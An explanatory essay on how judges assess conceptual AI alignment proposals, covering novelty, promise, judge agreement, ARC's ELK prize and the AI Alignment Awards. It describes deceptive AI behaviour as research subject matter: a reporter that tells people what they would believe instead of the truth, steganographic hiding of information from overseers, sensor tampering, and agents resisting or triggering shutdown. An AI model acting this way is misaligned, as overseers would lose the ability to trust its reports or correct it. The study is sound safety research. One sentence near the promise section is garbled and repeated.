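# Judging the Novelty and Promise of Alignment Proposals Without Ground Truth

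## What it means to judge an alignment proposal without ground truth

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure whether it deceives its users or exploits loopholes in its tests, then change the training and measure again. Other ideas concern systems that do not exist yet or situations that nobody can safely stage, and their proponents defend them by argument. Prize judges still have to decide which essays earn money, and mentors have to tell students which idea to spend the next few months on. They usually decide without ground truth, meaning an accepted answer, independent of whoever is judging, that would show whether a judgement was right.

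*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do even if nobody can write down the rule. Others are "hard to supervise" because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, and the paper counts choosing which research directions to pursue among these. The paper's concern is AI agents that do alignment research, but the same difficulty exists when both the researchers and the judges are human.

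### A conceptual proposal, and what makes it conceptual

A conceptual alignment proposal is an idea for making AI systems pursue intended goals. It rests mainly on argument, because no available experiment or proof settles it. The sealed-answers proposal is an invented example. A company trains an AI system to answer questions, and human graders reward the answers they believe. Once the system knows more than the graders, it may earn more reward with convincing answers than with true ones. The proposer wants the company to pick one question in a hundred at random, seal the system's answer, and grade it five years later, when events and better tools have revealed the truth. The system cannot tell which answers the company will seal, so the proposer argues that its safest policy is to answer every question truthfully.

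A researcher could try a small version now, with a delay of a week and questions whose answers the graders can look up. The results would be evidence about the system tested, but they wouldn't establish what a much more capable system would do once it understood the scheme, or whether it might try to influence the people who would be grading five years later.

Here, "conceptual" describes how people can check a proposal, not the thinking behind it. The distinction comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some fields, the main question is whether a number went up. In most sciences, the questions are looser, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, but people can rely on repeated experiments and formal methods such as proof. In conceptual fields, neither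 helps much, so people have to judge work by thinking and arguing about it before they can see the answer. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism. Einstein's theory of relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual in this sense because physicists could evaluate it by its predictions and mathematics.

Under this definition, a proposal can stop being conceptual once it becomes testable. Carlsmith observes that as AI systems improved, researchers became able to test hypotheses about deceptive systems, and about ways of overseeing them, that had begun as theory. The sealed-answers proposal might also become testable. But Carlsmith's criterion is whether a test is available by the time someone needs the evaluation, and a later test is little use to a judge who has to award a prize this month.

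He thinks the human record in evaluating conceptual research is "pretty weak", though better than nothing. This is his reading of intellectual history, and he offers no measurement to support it. He adds that philosophers often agree fairly well about which work is top quality even while they disagree about the answers. This matters for prizes and panels, because the members of a panel could all agree that an essay is excellent without agreeing on whether it is right.

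### What a judge cannot see

In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth challenged Carlsmith's definition with an example from biology. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found figures of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only reproduce both figures. He believed that the lower one rested on a mistaken assumption and really measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Wentworth argued that suspecting such a mistake takes conceptual thinking, so ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too. Carlsmith agreed, but replied that his definition concerned evaluation, and that biologists can plausibly test the suspicion once someone has stated it.

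Wentworth then considered a harder case, in which a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing any key conceptual piece. If the system names one, the researcher can usually verify that it is missing, but a reply that the paper looks good gives the researcher nothing to verify. Wentworth said he already has this problem with language models, which sometimes fail to point out a basic confusion in a model he has shown them.

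Carlsmith replied that, as long as the system is not deliberately withholding ideas, the same problem arises in other research. Engineers who ask an AI system for a more efficient model design can test the design they get, but they also need a way to get good suggestions from the system. He was looking for reasons why alignment research would be harder to automate than other research, and a general worry about missing ideas did not seem to him to be one. Wentworth roughly agreed with the comparison, but added that it left very uncertain which methods would ever make AI systems good at such work.

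The reply is fair as a comparison between fields, but it gives a judge no way to detect an omission. The engineers can at least run the design and see whether it trains faster. A judge of the sealed-answers proposal has no such test, and the proposal has a gap. The proposer explains why a system that cared about the five-year grade would tell the truth, but not how the system would come to care about it when only the ordinary grades shape it for the first five years. A judge who notices this can point it out, and the proposer will see it too. A judge who misses it writes "sound argument", and so does one who searched for a week and found nothing. Approval of a conceptual proposal is therefore weaker evidence than a specific criticism. How much weaker depends on how hard the judge looked, which readers can't tell from the verdict.

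Another participant in the discussion argued that this also affects who becomes a judge. In science, people with good judgement can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in, so bad ideas are abandoned. In philosophy, bad ideas survive and their defenders are never publicly shown to have poor judgement, so those defenders can reach senior positions and hire others like themselves. The participant called this a first approximation, and it is surely too sweeping as history. Still, a judge of conceptual proposals may work for years without ever seeing evidence that a particular judgement was wrong.

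### New to the author, to the judge or to the literature

Judges commonly score a proposal on its novelty, which is relative to what someone already knew. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are novel and valuable, and she distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody else has had it.

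In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, published by Interalia Magazine, Boden gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden would credit the girl with real imagination even though Shakespeare had the image first. The credit would be less secure if an adult had been talking around the topic with the girl and had introduced some of the key ideas.

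Suppose a student thinks of sealed answers, but somebody published the same scheme in a forum post years earlier. The idea is new to the student but not to the literature. It is also new to a judge who has never seen the post. Newness to the judge is a third sense of novelty, which Boden did not need, and it is the one that a panel's scores most directly reflect. A judge's novelty score is an estimate of newness to the literature, based on what that judge has read and remembers. If the judge has not read a precedent, the idea looks newer than it is, and the risk of this grows if the earlier author used different words. Judges also make the opposite mistake by taking a loose resemblance for an identical idea.

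Which sense matters depends on the purpose. A prize that pays for progress should reward what is new to the literature. A training programme testing whether its students have gained generative skill, a lasting ability to produce new and promising proposals, has reason to look at what was new to the student, because someone who reinvents a good idea unaided has exercised the same ability as its first inventor. Boden's exception then becomes a practical problem, since a mentor may supply much of an idea in conversation without either the mentor or the student noticing. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?*, a 2010 piece for the National Humanities Center, Boden also recommends asking how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative.

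### Promise: whether an idea deserves more work

The promise of a proposal is how much it deserves further work, which differs from the probability that it is correct. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan drew a similar distinction between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it by stating it more precisely, drawing out its consequences, testing them, and trying it on new problems. Nyrup's doctoral thesis on the subject gives the example of the nineteenth-century chemist Berzelius, who worked extensively on atomic weights to find out whether chemists should accept Dalton's atomic theory, while drawing attention to its many difficulties.

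Laudan also suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it has been solving problems faster than its rivals. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised this test with cognitive science in mind. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give a counterexample from physics. General relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, partly because few people were working on it, and then revived. Requiring a high rate of progress would have ruled out working on it during those years. The test also fails for a new alignment proposal, because the proposal has no record of solved problems.

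Duerr and Fischer instead propose weighing an idea's expected intellectual benefits against the time, money and mental effort needed to pursue it. The benefits are qualities such as explanatory power, coherence with other knowledge and fertility in producing further ideas, and at this stage a reasonable prospect of them is enough. They distinguish an absolute question, whether the idea is worth pursuing at all, from a comparative one, whether it is a better use of the same resources than the alternatives. A special case is a project expected to be informative whatever its result, such as the search for the Higgs boson, from which physicists expected to learn a great deal whether or not they found it.

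The sealed-answers proposal shows how this works for an idea that is probably false. Suppose a judge is considering giving a researcher one month to work on it and makes the following guesses, measuring value in months of research gained or saved.

| Outcome | Chance | Value | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme is right, and the month starts its development | 3% | 60 | 1.80 |
| The scheme fails, but a part is useful elsewhere, such as a list of questions whose answers reliably come out within a few years | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
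| The scheme fails for a reason that also rules out similar schemes | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Nothing comes of it | 27% | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is 3.35 months for one month spent. The judge should therefore approve the month unless a rival project has a higher expected value, even though the judge thinks the scheme as it stands has a 97% chance of being wrong or leading nowhere. If the judge moves the 3% in the first row to the last row, the expected value is 1.55 months, which is still more than the one month spent, so the case for approval does not depend on a small chance of a huge success.

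Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, has argued against this view because pursuing a doctrine that is likely to be false will probably lead to more falsehoods. He thinks it makes sense for a scientist to work on the weaker theory only as part of a community that is hedging its bets. Nyrup replies that a reliable test of a false theory will probably show that it is false, which is worth knowing. He points to the "fifth force", a supposed addition to gravity over distances of around 100 metres. Physicists regarded it as refuted by the end of 1990, but some continued the experiments because the apparatus was already in place and could set limits on other departures from Newton's law. There does have to be something left to learn, and Nyrup notes that there is as little point in investigating a hypothesis that is certain to be true as one that is certain to be false.

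Nyrup's answer seems right to me-free, general terms, but it relies on tests, and conceptual proposals are short of those.

Nyrup's answer relies on tests, and conceptual proposals have few of them. The nearest equivalent is a gap or counterexample that other people recognise once someone has pointed it out, like the missing step in the sealed-answers argument.

The figures in the table are also opinions. A second judge might give the scheme no chance of being right and put the two middle rows at 5% and 20%. The expected value would then be half a month, and that judge should refuse. Duerr and Fischer do not expect such weighing to reduce to a calculation in most cases, and they say competent people can disagree, because one may value simplicity where another values explanatory power. Judges may even be answering different questions. Nyrup separates the claim that somebody in a field should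 pursue an idea from the claim that a particular person should, and a mentor and a prize judge could give different scores for that reason alone.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose two judges score four proposals for promise, from 1 to 10. The last column gives each proposal's true worth, which we can know only because the example is made up.

| Proposal | First judge | Second judge | True worth |
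|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| B (sealed answers) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 9 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order. Four proposals make six pairs, and these judges differ only over B and C, so they agree on five pairs, or 83%. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs on average, but with only four proposals, two judges ranking at random would agree on at least five pairs one time in six. The measure can also understate disagreements that matter. If a prize goes to every proposal with a score of 6 or more, the first judge would award it to A and B, and the second to A and C.

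Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the proposals rather than noise, such as which judge read them or on what day. If both judges like fluent prose, and A is fluent while D is clumsy, that counts as a real difference and raises reliability. Validity is how well a score measures what it is meant to measure, here promise. The two judges' scores agree well but have almost no validity, because the first judge puts only one of the six pairs in the true order and the second puts none.

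Most experts in a field can be wrong about the same thing. Bowkis and colleagues recall that most nineteenth-century physicists accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Judges of conceptual proposals who have read the same essays and learned from the same mentors may share a mistake just as widely, with no experiment in prospect to expose it.

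Low agreement between two judges is more informative than high agreement in one respect, because it limits how accurate they can be on average. If a single true order exists, one judge must be wrong about each pair they order differently. Judges who agree on 60% of pairs therefore cannot have an average accuracy above 80%, and it could be as low as 20% if they are both wrong wherever they agree. Judges who agree on every pair could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%, so even perfect agreement does not guarantee that they are any good. The limit holds only if both judges are answering the same question, and for promise they may not be, as the mentor and the prize judge showed.

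Low reliability also limits what we can learn from a single score. Suppose that reliability is 0.3 and a proposal scores two points above average. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the best estimate is that new judges would score it only 0.6 points above average. A student whose second proposal scores two points higher than the first may have improved, or may have had a more lenient judge. Averaging over more judges reduces the errors that vary between judges, but not the errors they share.

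## The ELK prize: judging proposals by counterexample

Organisers can ask judges for specific objections instead of averaging their scores, since averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit then led by Paul Christiano, ran a contest on this principle in January and February 2022. It offered money for any proposal that it could not defeat with the objections it had already published, whereas in a contest such as the AI Alignment Awards, experts give their opinion of each essay.

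### A diamond that may only look safe

The contest concerned eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training an AI model to report honestly what it knows, including facts its trainers cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the building's traps and other devices in combinations too complicated for a person to follow. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes a camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

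Some actions would produce a good video by putting a fake diamond on the pedestal or a screen in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the predictor must represent the fake or the screen somewhere in its internal calculations. The trainers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions like whether the diamond is still in the room.

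They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also be honest in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give identical answers. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. Solving ELK requires a training method that reliably produces the direct translator.

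### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way that the world and the model's internal workings could be, in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that the strategy should produce in that case.
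4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the same training could produce instead.
5. The builder may reply that the case is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the reply succeeds, the breaker needs a new case. If it fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool colleagues watching the video, and then supply the correct answers for training. A reporter that copied the onlookers' beliefs would then get answers wrong in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that copies a more thorough onlooker, who checks for every trick a human operator could devise. That reporter would do well in training, but it would miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. The builder then proposes using AI assistants to improve human understanding.

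The breaker has to describe a clear failure. The reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and the model must understand the question and know that the answer is wrong. The failure doesn't have to be likely, only logically consistent and physically possible. Christiano and colleagues chose this worst-case standard because they feared that a strategy that worked on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. The standard also lets them consider many ideas quickly, without waiting for experiments. ARC acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

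### A test of novelty that entrants could check

ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which set out the rules, listed nine features of a hard case, taken from the counterexamples ARC had found so far. For example, the predictor's picture of the world can differ from the human one to any degree, and later investigation might never reveal tampering. An entry earned at least $5,000 if it worked in a case with all nine features, so that the breaker would have to add something new to defeat it. An entrant could also argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other. If ARC posted another counterexample during the contest, later entries had to deal with that too.

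The sealed-answers proposal, which grades answers five years later, would not have won. Under ARC's rules, the breaker may assume tampering that is never discovered. The training could then produce a system that predicts what the graders will believe in five years, when they would still think the diamond was safe. The proposer could have found this objection in the published list. Several real entrants suggested training on the judgements of better and better evaluators, and ARC raised much the same objection to their proposals.

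ARC's test therefore compares a proposal with earlier objections, whereas the three senses of novelty in the previous section compare it with earlier ideas. A proposal qualifies if no published objection defeats it, however old or original the idea is. Newness to ARC mainly affected the size of the prize. ARC offered $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It offered smaller sums for promising ideas it had already considered, because a major purpose of the contest was to support people in learning the problem.

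Much still depended on the judges' opinion. They had to decide whether a counterexample was new or a variation on an old one. Some entrants proposed that the reporter choose a few parts of the predictor to read. ARC's objection had the same structure as one in the original report but was not technically identical, and ARC called it "a little bit ambiguous" whether such entries deserved a prize. It seldom had to decide, because most of them had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample. The judges also had to assess whether an entry was precise enough and how promising it was. They held entries that looked only at a model's behaviour to a higher standard, because they suspected that the approach could not work. ARC told entrants that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

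The method also needs a problem with a precise definition of failure. ELK has one because ARC restricted it to clearly wrong answers to straightforward questions. A breaker would find it harder to construct a counterexample to a proposal to make AI systems wise, or to improve how companies decide what to build.

### One winning proposal and the case that defeats it

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar won a prize for making the predictor depend on the reporter, whose help it doesn't need to produce its video in ARC's original design. The part of their model that produces the video has to get its information by asking the reporter questions in ordinary language. A human simulator would pass on only what a person would believe, so the predictions would be less accurate wherever the model understood more than a person does. A direct translator would pass on more, so training for accurate predictions should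 favour it, provided that some of the training videos take superhuman understanding to predict.

The first counterexample uses steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text. If the reporter has four ways to phrase each answer, its choice of phrasing can carry two bits, so a hundred answers can carry 200 bits in a code that people can't read. Training could then produce a reporter whose answers match what people would believe, while the phrasing carries the information the model needs to predict the video. The reporter could also hide information by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. ARC believed that such channels were essentially always available, so proposals defeated by this counterexample received an honourable mention, worth $1,000, but not a prize.

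Krakovna, Varma and Kumar had anticipated the problem. They suggested penalising answers that were long or varied too much, as well as questions and answers that did not look human. If only one phrasing is allowed, the 200 bits disappear. Penalising variation should also discourage arbitrary answers, as long as these vary more than true answers.

In the breaker's second case, which is harder to block, the reporter picks one complete, consistent description of the world from the many that fit the video, and hides information in that choice. ARC's simplest example is the far side of the moon. Nothing in the video depends on what happens there, so the reporter could describe it in many ways without contradicting its other answers. The builder can deal with that example by avoiding irrelevant questions. But when someone may have tampered with the camera, the video also leaves many relevant facts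 open, including whether they did. In the discussion below the proposal, one of the three proposers agreed that simple penalties do not solve the general problem.

ARC was not sure that a model could use this second code efficiently. It assumed that a model could in some cases, and considered this a substantive extra assumption. Proposals that survived the first case and failed only in the second therefore won prizes. Whether a proposal won $1,000 or at least $5,000 depended on how large an assumption the judges thought the second case required. Entrants could read the reasoning and dispute it, which they could not have done with only a score out of ten. But another judge might have set the boundary between the prizes differently.

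### Thirty-two prizes and six basic ideas

The first round covered entries received before 14 January. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes, the largest being $20,000 for Sam Marks. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 that the rules had offered for the best new ideas.

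ARC sorted the winners into six groups. In the table, a team counts as one entry, and one person appears in two groups.

| Basic idea | Entries listed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter's answers useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides information in its choice among possible worlds |
| Penalise the reporter for using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Working out what a person will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
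| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A stronger predictor may work in a completely new way, for which simulating a human is easier than translating |
| Compress the predictor's internal state before the reporter reads it | 2 | The compressed state may record what a person would believe |
| Require similar answers when the predictor's internal state is similar | 1 | A small internal change, like adding the word "not", may stand for a large change in the world |
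| Alter the predictor's state to make the reporter change one answer, then check the other answers | 1 | The reporter may detect the alteration and answer as a person would in the imagined situation |

Sixteen of the 29 listed entries used the same basic idea as Krakovna and her co-authors. ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. It had already considered most of the approaches, although several entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

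The figure of 16 depends on how ARC sorted the entries. In the most common version, a second model used the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. In others, it had to predict future observations, or tamper with sensors or defend them. ARC grouped these versions because they were conceptually similar and faced the same difficulty. A judge who sorted them by what an engineer would have to build might have found more variety.

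This much repetition is disappointing for a prize meant to find ideas the field lacks. It would matter less in a test of generative skill, where reinventing an idea unaided also counts. But these entrants had some help from ARC, which had published a long report full of worked examples, suggested which directions were most promising, and offered feedback on rough outlines. Some of the repetition probably came from this shared guidance.

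### Dividing the credit for an idea

ARC also gave prizes to four people for proposals they had made before the contest. One of them estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested using the Shapley value to split the prize. This rule from game theory credits each contributor with the average amount they add across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

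The calculation sets the value of having the idea at 1 and assumes that Viteri alone would have reached 0. The winner alone would have reached 0.5 on average. Viteri adds 0 if he joins first and 0.5 if he joins second, which averages 0.25. The winner adds 0.5 if he joins first and 1 if he joins second, which averages 0.75. The winner therefore asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money, and believed it had.

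The assumption that Viteri had no chance of reaching the idea alone is doubtful, because he later won $10,000 for his own proposal. If his chance was 20%, his share would be the average of 0.2 and 0.5, or 35%. The winner's figure of one half is also only a guess about his own thinking. A training programme would need similar guesses to separate a student's contribution from a mentor's, and students might not always remember which comment prompted an idea.

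### How good were the judgements?

Only ARC judged the entries, so nobody knows how often a second team would have reached the same verdicts. ARC reported that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It said it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of an idea's value, since many interesting submissions had failed to meet the condition about counterexamples.

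At least one verdict seems to have rested on a misreading. After the results came out, a prizewinner argued that ARC had no counterexample to one of their other entries. An ARC researcher grouped the entry with those that steganography defeats, then admitted to misremembering it, and later realised that most of the discussion had been about a different submission by the same person. The researcher then sketched another counterexample, which seemed likely to work but was not yet precise. The entry may well have deserved to fail, but ARC did not have the right reason at first. The entrant could expose the mistake because ARC had given a reason for its verdict.

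Clearing the bar did not necessarily mean that an idea was promising. Holden Karnofsky had announced his participation in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. His proposals would have earned $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board and could not accept a prize. He estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours in total, a good part of it away from a computer. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had talked about AI safety a great deal, including with Christiano. He said he had not found solutions that he would be excited about for making real progress on alignment, but he had learned the problem well enough to criticise ARC's account of it.

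A forum moderator who later featured one of ARC's follow-up posts had a similar impression of the whole contest. The moderator did not know of anyone who had found any of the proposed solutions, or at least any new one, incredibly promising. This is one reader's recollection, but it fits the unclaimed $50,000 and ARC's statement that it had already considered most of the approaches.

### What became of the ideas

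In their 2021 report, Christiano and his co-authors hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. Shortly after the contest, co-author Mark Xu thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case. In November 2022, Christiano presented a different approach in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The aim was to understand why a model's predictions normally come out well, and to flag cases where a good-looking result has some other cause. For example, the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the room, but it can also show one because it has been tampered with.

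By October 2024, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in its original report, although a few were somewhat related to its current work (*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*). It still regarded anomaly detection as the most promising way to tell such causes apart. Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried a large variety of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

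ARC has since moved further from the contest's ideas. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers writes that ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. ARC now concentrates on estimating how a neural network will behave by analysing its internal structure, without relying on samples of its outputs. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives this programme about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

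This history is weak evidence about the original judgements. A research group can drop a good idea because it prefers another, and here the same group both judged the ideas and later dropped them. A proper check would have had outside researchers develop some winning and some rejected proposals without knowing which had won.

The prize may have been a better way to find researchers than to find ideas. Jacob Hilton, who won in the first round, is now ARC's vice-president of research. But he is a single example, chosen with hindsight, and ARC both gave him the prize and appointed him.

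In 2026 ARC launched another contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, for algorithms that estimate the behaviour of simple neural networks with random weights. The organisers can check an estimate's accuracy by running the network many times, but they had no comparable way to measure a strategy for the SmartVault.

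## The AI Alignment Awards: judging essays by expert opinion

In most contests, experts read the essays and decide which are best, without a published list of objections that an entry must survive. The AI Alignment Awards worked this way between late 2022 and July 2023. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, the organisers said they wanted to find promising researchers, draw attention to two problems and make some progress on them. They were looking mainly for people who had never worked on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported the contest with a $75,000 grant.

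### Goal misgeneralization and the shutdown problem

Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent that learned by trial and error keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a developer trains a cleaning robot in houses where all the rubbish happens to lie on red carpets. The robot may learn to clean red carpets rather than remove rubbish, and the developer will not notice, because both goals earn the same reward. In a house where the rubbish is on a wooden floor, the robot will skilfully clean a red carpet that is already clean and leave the rubbish where it is.

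The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that can achieve more by staying on has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers compensate by making shutdown attractive, it may have a reason to press the button itself. Corrigibility is the broader property of letting people correct an AI system or turn it off.

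### Two rounds and a scoring rule

Entrants wrote up to 500 words and could attach longer material. Four alignment researchers judged the first round. The second-round judges were Nate Soares (then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Richard Ngo (who worked at OpenAI), and John Wentworth.

A reader of the launch post quoted rules under which judges would grade the essays blind. Judges would give 25% of the score for understanding the problem, 50% for explaining how the proposal addressed it or otherwise advanced alignment, and 25% for explaining the proposal's limitations. Essays scoring at least 85 would reach the second round, so one with full marks for understanding and limitations would have needed only 35 of the other 50 points. None of the criteria covered novelty, and a clear writer with a weak idea could do well on all of them. The organisers replied that they had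 posted an old version of the rules by accident, so the judges may have used different weights.

The contest drew 118 submissions. Seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each. About one entry in 17 won a prize, compared with one in six in the ELK contest.

### What the judges praised

The organisers published one judge's comment on each winner.

| Winner | Prize | Idea | Judge's comment, in brief |
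|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | Agents with no preference about when they shut down | Soares: a great start, but too long, and some consequences need more work |
| Thane Ruthenis | $11,000 | A mathematical framework for predicting which wrong goal an AI system will learn | Wentworth: unusually strong grasp of the issue, weak proposal |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions on an agent conflict | Soares: a useful tool for analysing proposals |
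| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | $6,000 | Training an agent together with a simplified explanation of its behaviour | Ngo: rough, with ideas that could be promising |
| Ethan Perez and three colleagues | $6,000 | Using language models to write tests for language models | Ngo: limited tests, but useful data |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | Making shutdown worthwhile for an agent because people may correct its beliefs and restart it | Ngo: a step towards formalising an important case |
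| Paul de Font-Reaulx | $5,000 | Predicting people's preferences from how their values depend on each other | Wentworth: interesting and new to him, with little technical development |

Only Ngo's comment on de Sousa describes a winner's ideas as potentially promising, and no judge predicted that a proposal would work. Wentworth wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", as Ruthenis recognised, but praised Ruthenis for understanding a part of the problem that people usually understand less well. Such understanding is a sensible reason to give $11,000 if the aim is to find researchers. But the prize is then poor evidence of skill at generating ideas, because a student could win by understanding a problem deeply without having a good idea for solving it.

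Wentworth called de Font-Reaulx's main idea "novel-to-me". The idea was to represent how people value some things for the sake of others, in a structure like the diagrams statisticians use for chains of probabilities. A reader replied that the computer scientist Yoav Shoham had attempted a similar formalism, and linked to two papers. The essay may still have added something to Shoham's work, but Wentworth was right to claim only that the idea was new to him.

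Snyder's entry was easier to judge because it contained a proof, which anyone can check. He considered an agent choosing between actions that affect both its chance of being shut down and its utility, a measure of how well it achieves its goals. His first condition is that when two actions have the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with higher expected utility. His second is that the agent should prefer one action to another if it gives more utility both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. An agent that meets this second condition will not sacrifice utility just to change its chance of shutdown. The two conditions can conflict, as an invented example shows.

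| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| D | 10% | 7 | 1 | 1.6 |

The agent prefers A to B, because the chance of shutdown is the same and A has the higher expected utility. It prefers B to C, because B is better whether or not shutdown happens. For the same two reasons, it prefers C to D and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so the agent cannot satisfy both conditions and have consistent preferences.

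Soares valued the result because it lets readers ask which condition any shutdown proposal gives up, and why. Here his opinion as a judge concerned only the proof's usefulness, since its correctness did not depend on him.

### The dispute over the judges and the criteria

Critics objected to the contest as soon as it opened. One machine-learning researcher skimmed the publication records of the four people then listed as judges and found only one first-author paper among them at a top machine-learning conference. He did not doubt that they could judge well, but he guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would conclude that alignment was a concern of people who knew little about machine learning, or that the field dismissed ordinary peer review.

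Sam Bowman, who was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected the judgements to be fair, but thought established researchers would be suspicious of large sums awarded on subjective criteria by judges from a small community. The Inverse Scaling Prize had some of the same problems, which its organizers reduced by using a more precise and partly quantifiable rubric, a larger and more diverse panel, and outside reviewers.

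Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on corrigibility, worried about how Soares and Wentworth would judge less radical proposals, because he associated them with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution. Holtman considered the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved and thought the main difficulty was getting companies to use the solutions. Another participant doubted this, because a method that works in a mathematical model may fail when developers have to train a real system to follow it. Holtman and Soares disagreed about what remained to be solved, so they could have given the same essay very different scores even if both had judged it carefully.

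The organisers replied that few people had thought seriously about the two problems. Soares was first author of a founding paper on corrigibility, and Lauro Langosco, who judged the first round, was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralization. A famous professor who had never worked on either problem might be easier to impress with an old idea. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were preferable, other things being equal, but they thought researchers had not yet defined the problems well enough for precise grading. A detailed rubric would have required them to decide in advance what counted as progress, and could have penalised an entrant who found a better way to state the problem, which was one of the things they had asked entrants to do.

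The reply defends the loose criteria well but the panel less well. When a rubric leaves much to the judges, their shared assumptions influence the result more, so having a wider range of judges matters more. Holtman volunteered, but his name is not on the final list. Still, the prize for Perez's team, whose work tested existing language models, suggests that the panel was open to more than radical theory.

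### What became of Thornley's proposal

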